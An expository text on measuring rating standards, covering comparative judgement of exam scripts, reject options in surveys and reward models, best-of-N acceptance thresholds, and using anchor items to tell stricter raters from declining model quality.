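Exam boards can use old scripts as anchors when they set grade boundaries. Judges compare scripts from this year's exam with scripts from an earlier one, and the results show which mark on the new paper is equivalent to a given mark on the old one. But the two groups of students answered different questions, so a judge may be more impressed by a high score on an easy paper than by an equally good performance on a hard one.

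Benton, Leech and Hughes (2020), in *Does comparative judgement of scripts provide an effective means of maintaining standards*, tested how well judges allow for this. They split a 100-mark mathematics exam into two 50-mark halves. The same 16,345 students had taken both, averaging 30.2 on the first and 25.2 on the second, so the second half was 5 marks harder.

Six experienced markers then judged 300 pairs of half-scripts. Each pair contained one student's answers to the first half and another student's answers to the second, without any marks on them. The researchers fitted the equation

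log-odds that the second-half script wins = *a* + *b* × *d*

where *d* is the second-half script's mark minus the first-half script's mark. The judges consider two scripts equally good when the log-odds are zero, which happens at *d* = −*a*/*b*. If the judges had treated the two halves as equally hard, this point would have been at zero.

It was at −3.4, which means the judges treated the second half as 3.4 marks harder. All six judges got the direction right. When two scripts had the same mark, the judges chose the one from the harder half about 80 percent of the time.

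The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 2.4 to 4.3 marks. This is narrow for 300 judgments, which typically take two to six minutes each, but it excludes the true difference of 5. The judges allowed for only about two thirds of the extra difficulty, and collecting more judgments of the same kind would narrow the interval without correcting that underestimate.

The method failed more seriously with two chemistry papers. Students scored 5.4 marks lower on the second paper, but the judges' choices implied that it was 1.3 marks easier, with an interval from 0.7 marks harder to 3.3 marks easier. The two papers covered different content, unlike those in a normal year-to-year comparison. One judge appears to have re-marked the scripts and then made a fixed allowance of about 4 marks in the wrong direction.

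A summarization team can avoid this problem by having the anchor and the new summary cover the same article. If they cover different articles, raters have to judge how hard each article was to summarize, and the mathematics trial suggests that even experts will adjust too little for the difference in difficulty.

### Letting the rater refuse

A *reject option* lets the rater refuse every output shown. Market researchers have long had reason to want one in MaxDiff, a common type of survey in which people see a few items at a time and pick the best and the worst. Sawtooth Software, which sells tools for such surveys, acknowledges that someone who dislikes every item can't be distinguished from someone who likes them all. Orme, in research for the company, adds a second question to each set that asks whether all, some or none of the items are important. Together, the answers place a threshold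 on the scale.

Rho and Lee apply a similar idea to reward models. In their model, a rater sees several responses to a prompt and either picks the best or rejects them all. Each response has a reward

R = *q* − *c*

where *q* is its quality and *c* is the quality at which the rater is equally inclined to accept or reject a response shown alone. The threshold *c* can differ between prompts, because people may tolerate small errors in a poem that they wouldn't accept in a factual answer. With the same kind of noise that leads to the Bradley-Terry model, the probabilities are

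P(choose response *i*) = exp(Rᵢ) / (1 + sum of exp(R) over all responses shown)

P(reject all) = 1 / (1 + sum of exp(R) over all responses shown)

Dividing the first formula by the second and taking the logarithm gives

Rᵢ = log(P(choose response *i*) / P(reject all))

The reward is therefore the log-odds of choosing a response over rejecting everything. A response is acceptable when its reward is positive. Adding a constant to every reward would change the predicted number of rejections, so the data now determine that constant, which ordinary comparisons cannot.

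In the example with summaries A and B, if *c* is 0, the rater at first chooses A 67 percent of the time, chooses B 24 percent of the time, and rejects both 9 percent of the time. After both summaries get worse by 3 points, the rater chooses A 24 percent of the time, chooses B 9 percent of the time, and rejects both 67 percent of the time. A still gets 73 percent of the choices between A and B, but the rise in rejections shows that the summaries got worse.

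A rater who rejects both summaries doesn't say which is better. After the decline, two thirds of the judgments would contain no information about how A compares with B, just when the team most needs to know which version to repair. A follow-up question like Orme's avoids this because the rater always picks a winner first, then says whether it is acceptable.

The number of responses on the screen also affects the rejection rate. Under Rho and Lee's formula, a rater rejects a single response with a reward of −1 about 73 percent of the time, but rejects a set of four such responses 40 percent of the time, because each additional response gives the rater another chance to overrate one. A team that moves from showing two responses to showing four would see fewer rejections even if quality and standards stayed the same.

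Rho and Lee note that annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* could reject both responses by marking them as invalid, but that the developers removed those cases before training.

### Testing a reward model that can refuse

The reject option gives a reward model's scores a zero point, but false acceptances still doubled in Rho and Lee's best-of-N test. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold for accepting a response as the number of responses grows.

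They set the bar using prompts for which the language model rarely writes anything acceptable. Suppose 95 percent of single responses to these prompts get an estimated reward below 0. With 32 responses, there is an 81 percent chance that at least one scores above 0. To keep that chance at 5 percent, the bar must be so high that each response has only a 0.16 percent chance of clearing it. In general, the threshold τ satisfies

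F(τ)^N = F(0)

where F(*r*) is the share of single responses with an estimated reward of *r* or lower. In the experiment, the threshold rose from 0.26 for four responses to 0.75 for 32.

The system generates the responses in batches. In the version Rho and Lee highlight, it writes 16 responses and returns the best one if its score clears the threshold for 16. Otherwise, it writes 16 more and returns the best of all 32 if that response clears the threshold for 32. If it doesn't, the system can decline to answer.

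The stricter rule reduced false acceptances by 70 percent, from 210 to 63, and raised the share of approved responses that were acceptable from 88.0 to 94.3 percent. The average true score of the selected responses fell only slightly, from 0.486 to 0.466. But the rule also rejected good responses. If the counts and percentages describe the same test, it approved about a third fewer acceptable responses.

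The 70 percent reduction measures the benefit of the higher thresholds, not of adding a reject option, because the baseline's reward model had learned from the same rejections.

The sentiment classifier that replaced human judges scored each movie-review continuation from −1 to 1, and rejecting both continuations always scored 0. A program added random noise to these three scores and picked the highest. With this much noise, the simulated rater would reject two perfect continuations about 16 percent of the time and accept one of two terrible ones about 42 percent of the time. It is encouraging that the reward model still learned something useful. But the rejection threshold stayed at 0 for every prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would cope with raters who become stricter.

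### The moving standard returns

The threshold *c* is a standard, like *s*. If *c* rises by 3 while the summaries stay the same, the rater rejects both 67 percent of the time, the same rate as if both summaries had become 3 points worse. A reject option therefore makes it possible to detect a general decline again, but it also brings back the false alarms that comparisons avoided when raters' standards changed.

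Rho and Lee treat a high rejection rate as a sign that the language model is weak and needs more training. That is reasonable for judgments collected over a short period, but over ten weeks a high rate could instead mean that the raters have seen better work and now expect more.

The Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues studied suggest that this happens, since visitors increasingly rejected both answers even when the models had not changed. The overall share of rejections would be harder to interpret because the site keeps adding better models, so visitors could become pickier while that share stayed flat. Following the same pairs of models over time removes this problem, but the rejection rate can still rise if visitors ask harder questions, even if their standards stay the same.

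Discarding rejections to balance a dataset in which they greatly outnumber choices can also shift the zero. Rho and Lee warn against this, because discarding half of the rejections doubles the odds of choosing a response over rejecting everything. Every estimated reward then rises by log 2, or about 0.69, and some unacceptable responses appear acceptable.

### Separating a stricter rater from a worse model

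An anchor can resolve the ambiguity in both ratings and rejections. Suppose the average rating of new summaries falls by 3 points over ten weeks, while the rating of an unchanged old summary falls by 1. With rating = *q* − *s*,

change in the anchor's rating = −(rise in *s*) = −1

change in the new summaries' rating = (change in *q*) − (rise in *s*) = −3

change in *q* = −3 + 1 = −2

The raters' higher standard accounts for 1 point of the fall, and a real decline in quality accounts for the other 2.

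The same subtraction works for rejections if the team converts the rates to log-odds. Suppose raters at first accept both the anchor and the typical new summary 88 percent of the time when they see each one alone (log-odds of 2). Later they accept the anchor 73 percent of the time (log-odds of 1) and new summaries 27 percent of the time (log-odds of −1). The log-odds fell by 1 for the anchor and by 3 for the new summaries, so quality has fallen by 2.

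Both calculations assume that the higher standard affects the anchor and the new summaries equally, but listening tests give reason to doubt this. Cooper and Yamagishi cite an experiment with MUSHRA, a format in which listeners hear several systems together with a reference recording and one or more anchors. The experimenters kept the anchors constant and varied the other samples, and scores still changed depending on whether the test had more good samples or more poor ones.

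Anchors therefore don't stop listeners from stretching their scale. Whether a team can correct for the stretching depends on how the anchors' scores move. In a MUSHRA test, the anchors are normally deliberately degraded recordings that score near the bottom of the scale, while the reference scores at the top. Scores for samples in the middle can move a long way while both ends stay in place. King and Karaiskos make a similar point about the Blizzard Challenge, where natural speech can fix the top of the five-point scale but only the competing systems calibrate the rest.

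Anchors at several levels of quality help with this. Suppose a weak anchor's rating falls from 3 to 2 and a strong anchor's rating stays at 5, while the new summaries fall from 4 to 2. With only the strong anchor, the team would attribute the whole 2-point fall to the model. But the new summaries now get the same rating as the weak anchor, which used to get a 3, so on the old scale they have fallen from 4 to 3. Lower quality accounts for 1 point of the fall, and the raters' stricter standard accounts for the other.

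An anchor can also reveal a decline that barely shows in the average rating. Suppose an anchor has a quality of 5 and four new summaries have qualities of 6, 7, 8 and 9. A fault then lowers the quality of each new summary by 3.5 points. The table shows the ratings that range-frequency theory predicts on a 1-to-5 scale if range and rank count equally and the rater judges each set of five by itself.

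| | Quality before | Rating before | Quality after | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 5 | 1 | 5 | 4.2 |
| New summaries, on average | 7.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 2.9 |
| New summaries minus anchor | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1 | −1.3 |

The new summaries' average rating falls by only 0.6 points, because the rater spreads the scores over whatever summaries are present. The anchor's rating rises by more than 3 points, because it now looks good beside the others. The new summaries' average minus the anchor's rating falls by 3.8 points, close to the true decline of 3.5.

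An anchor only works if raters judge it afresh each time. *Measuring the intensity of emotions* warns that people easily remember emotional pictures and may repeat their earlier ratings. If a rater recognizes the old summary and gives it a 4 out of habit, that rating would hide a rise in the rater's standard, and the team would blame the model for the lower ratings of everything else. Using a large pool of anchors, so that each rater rarely sees the same one, makes this less likely.
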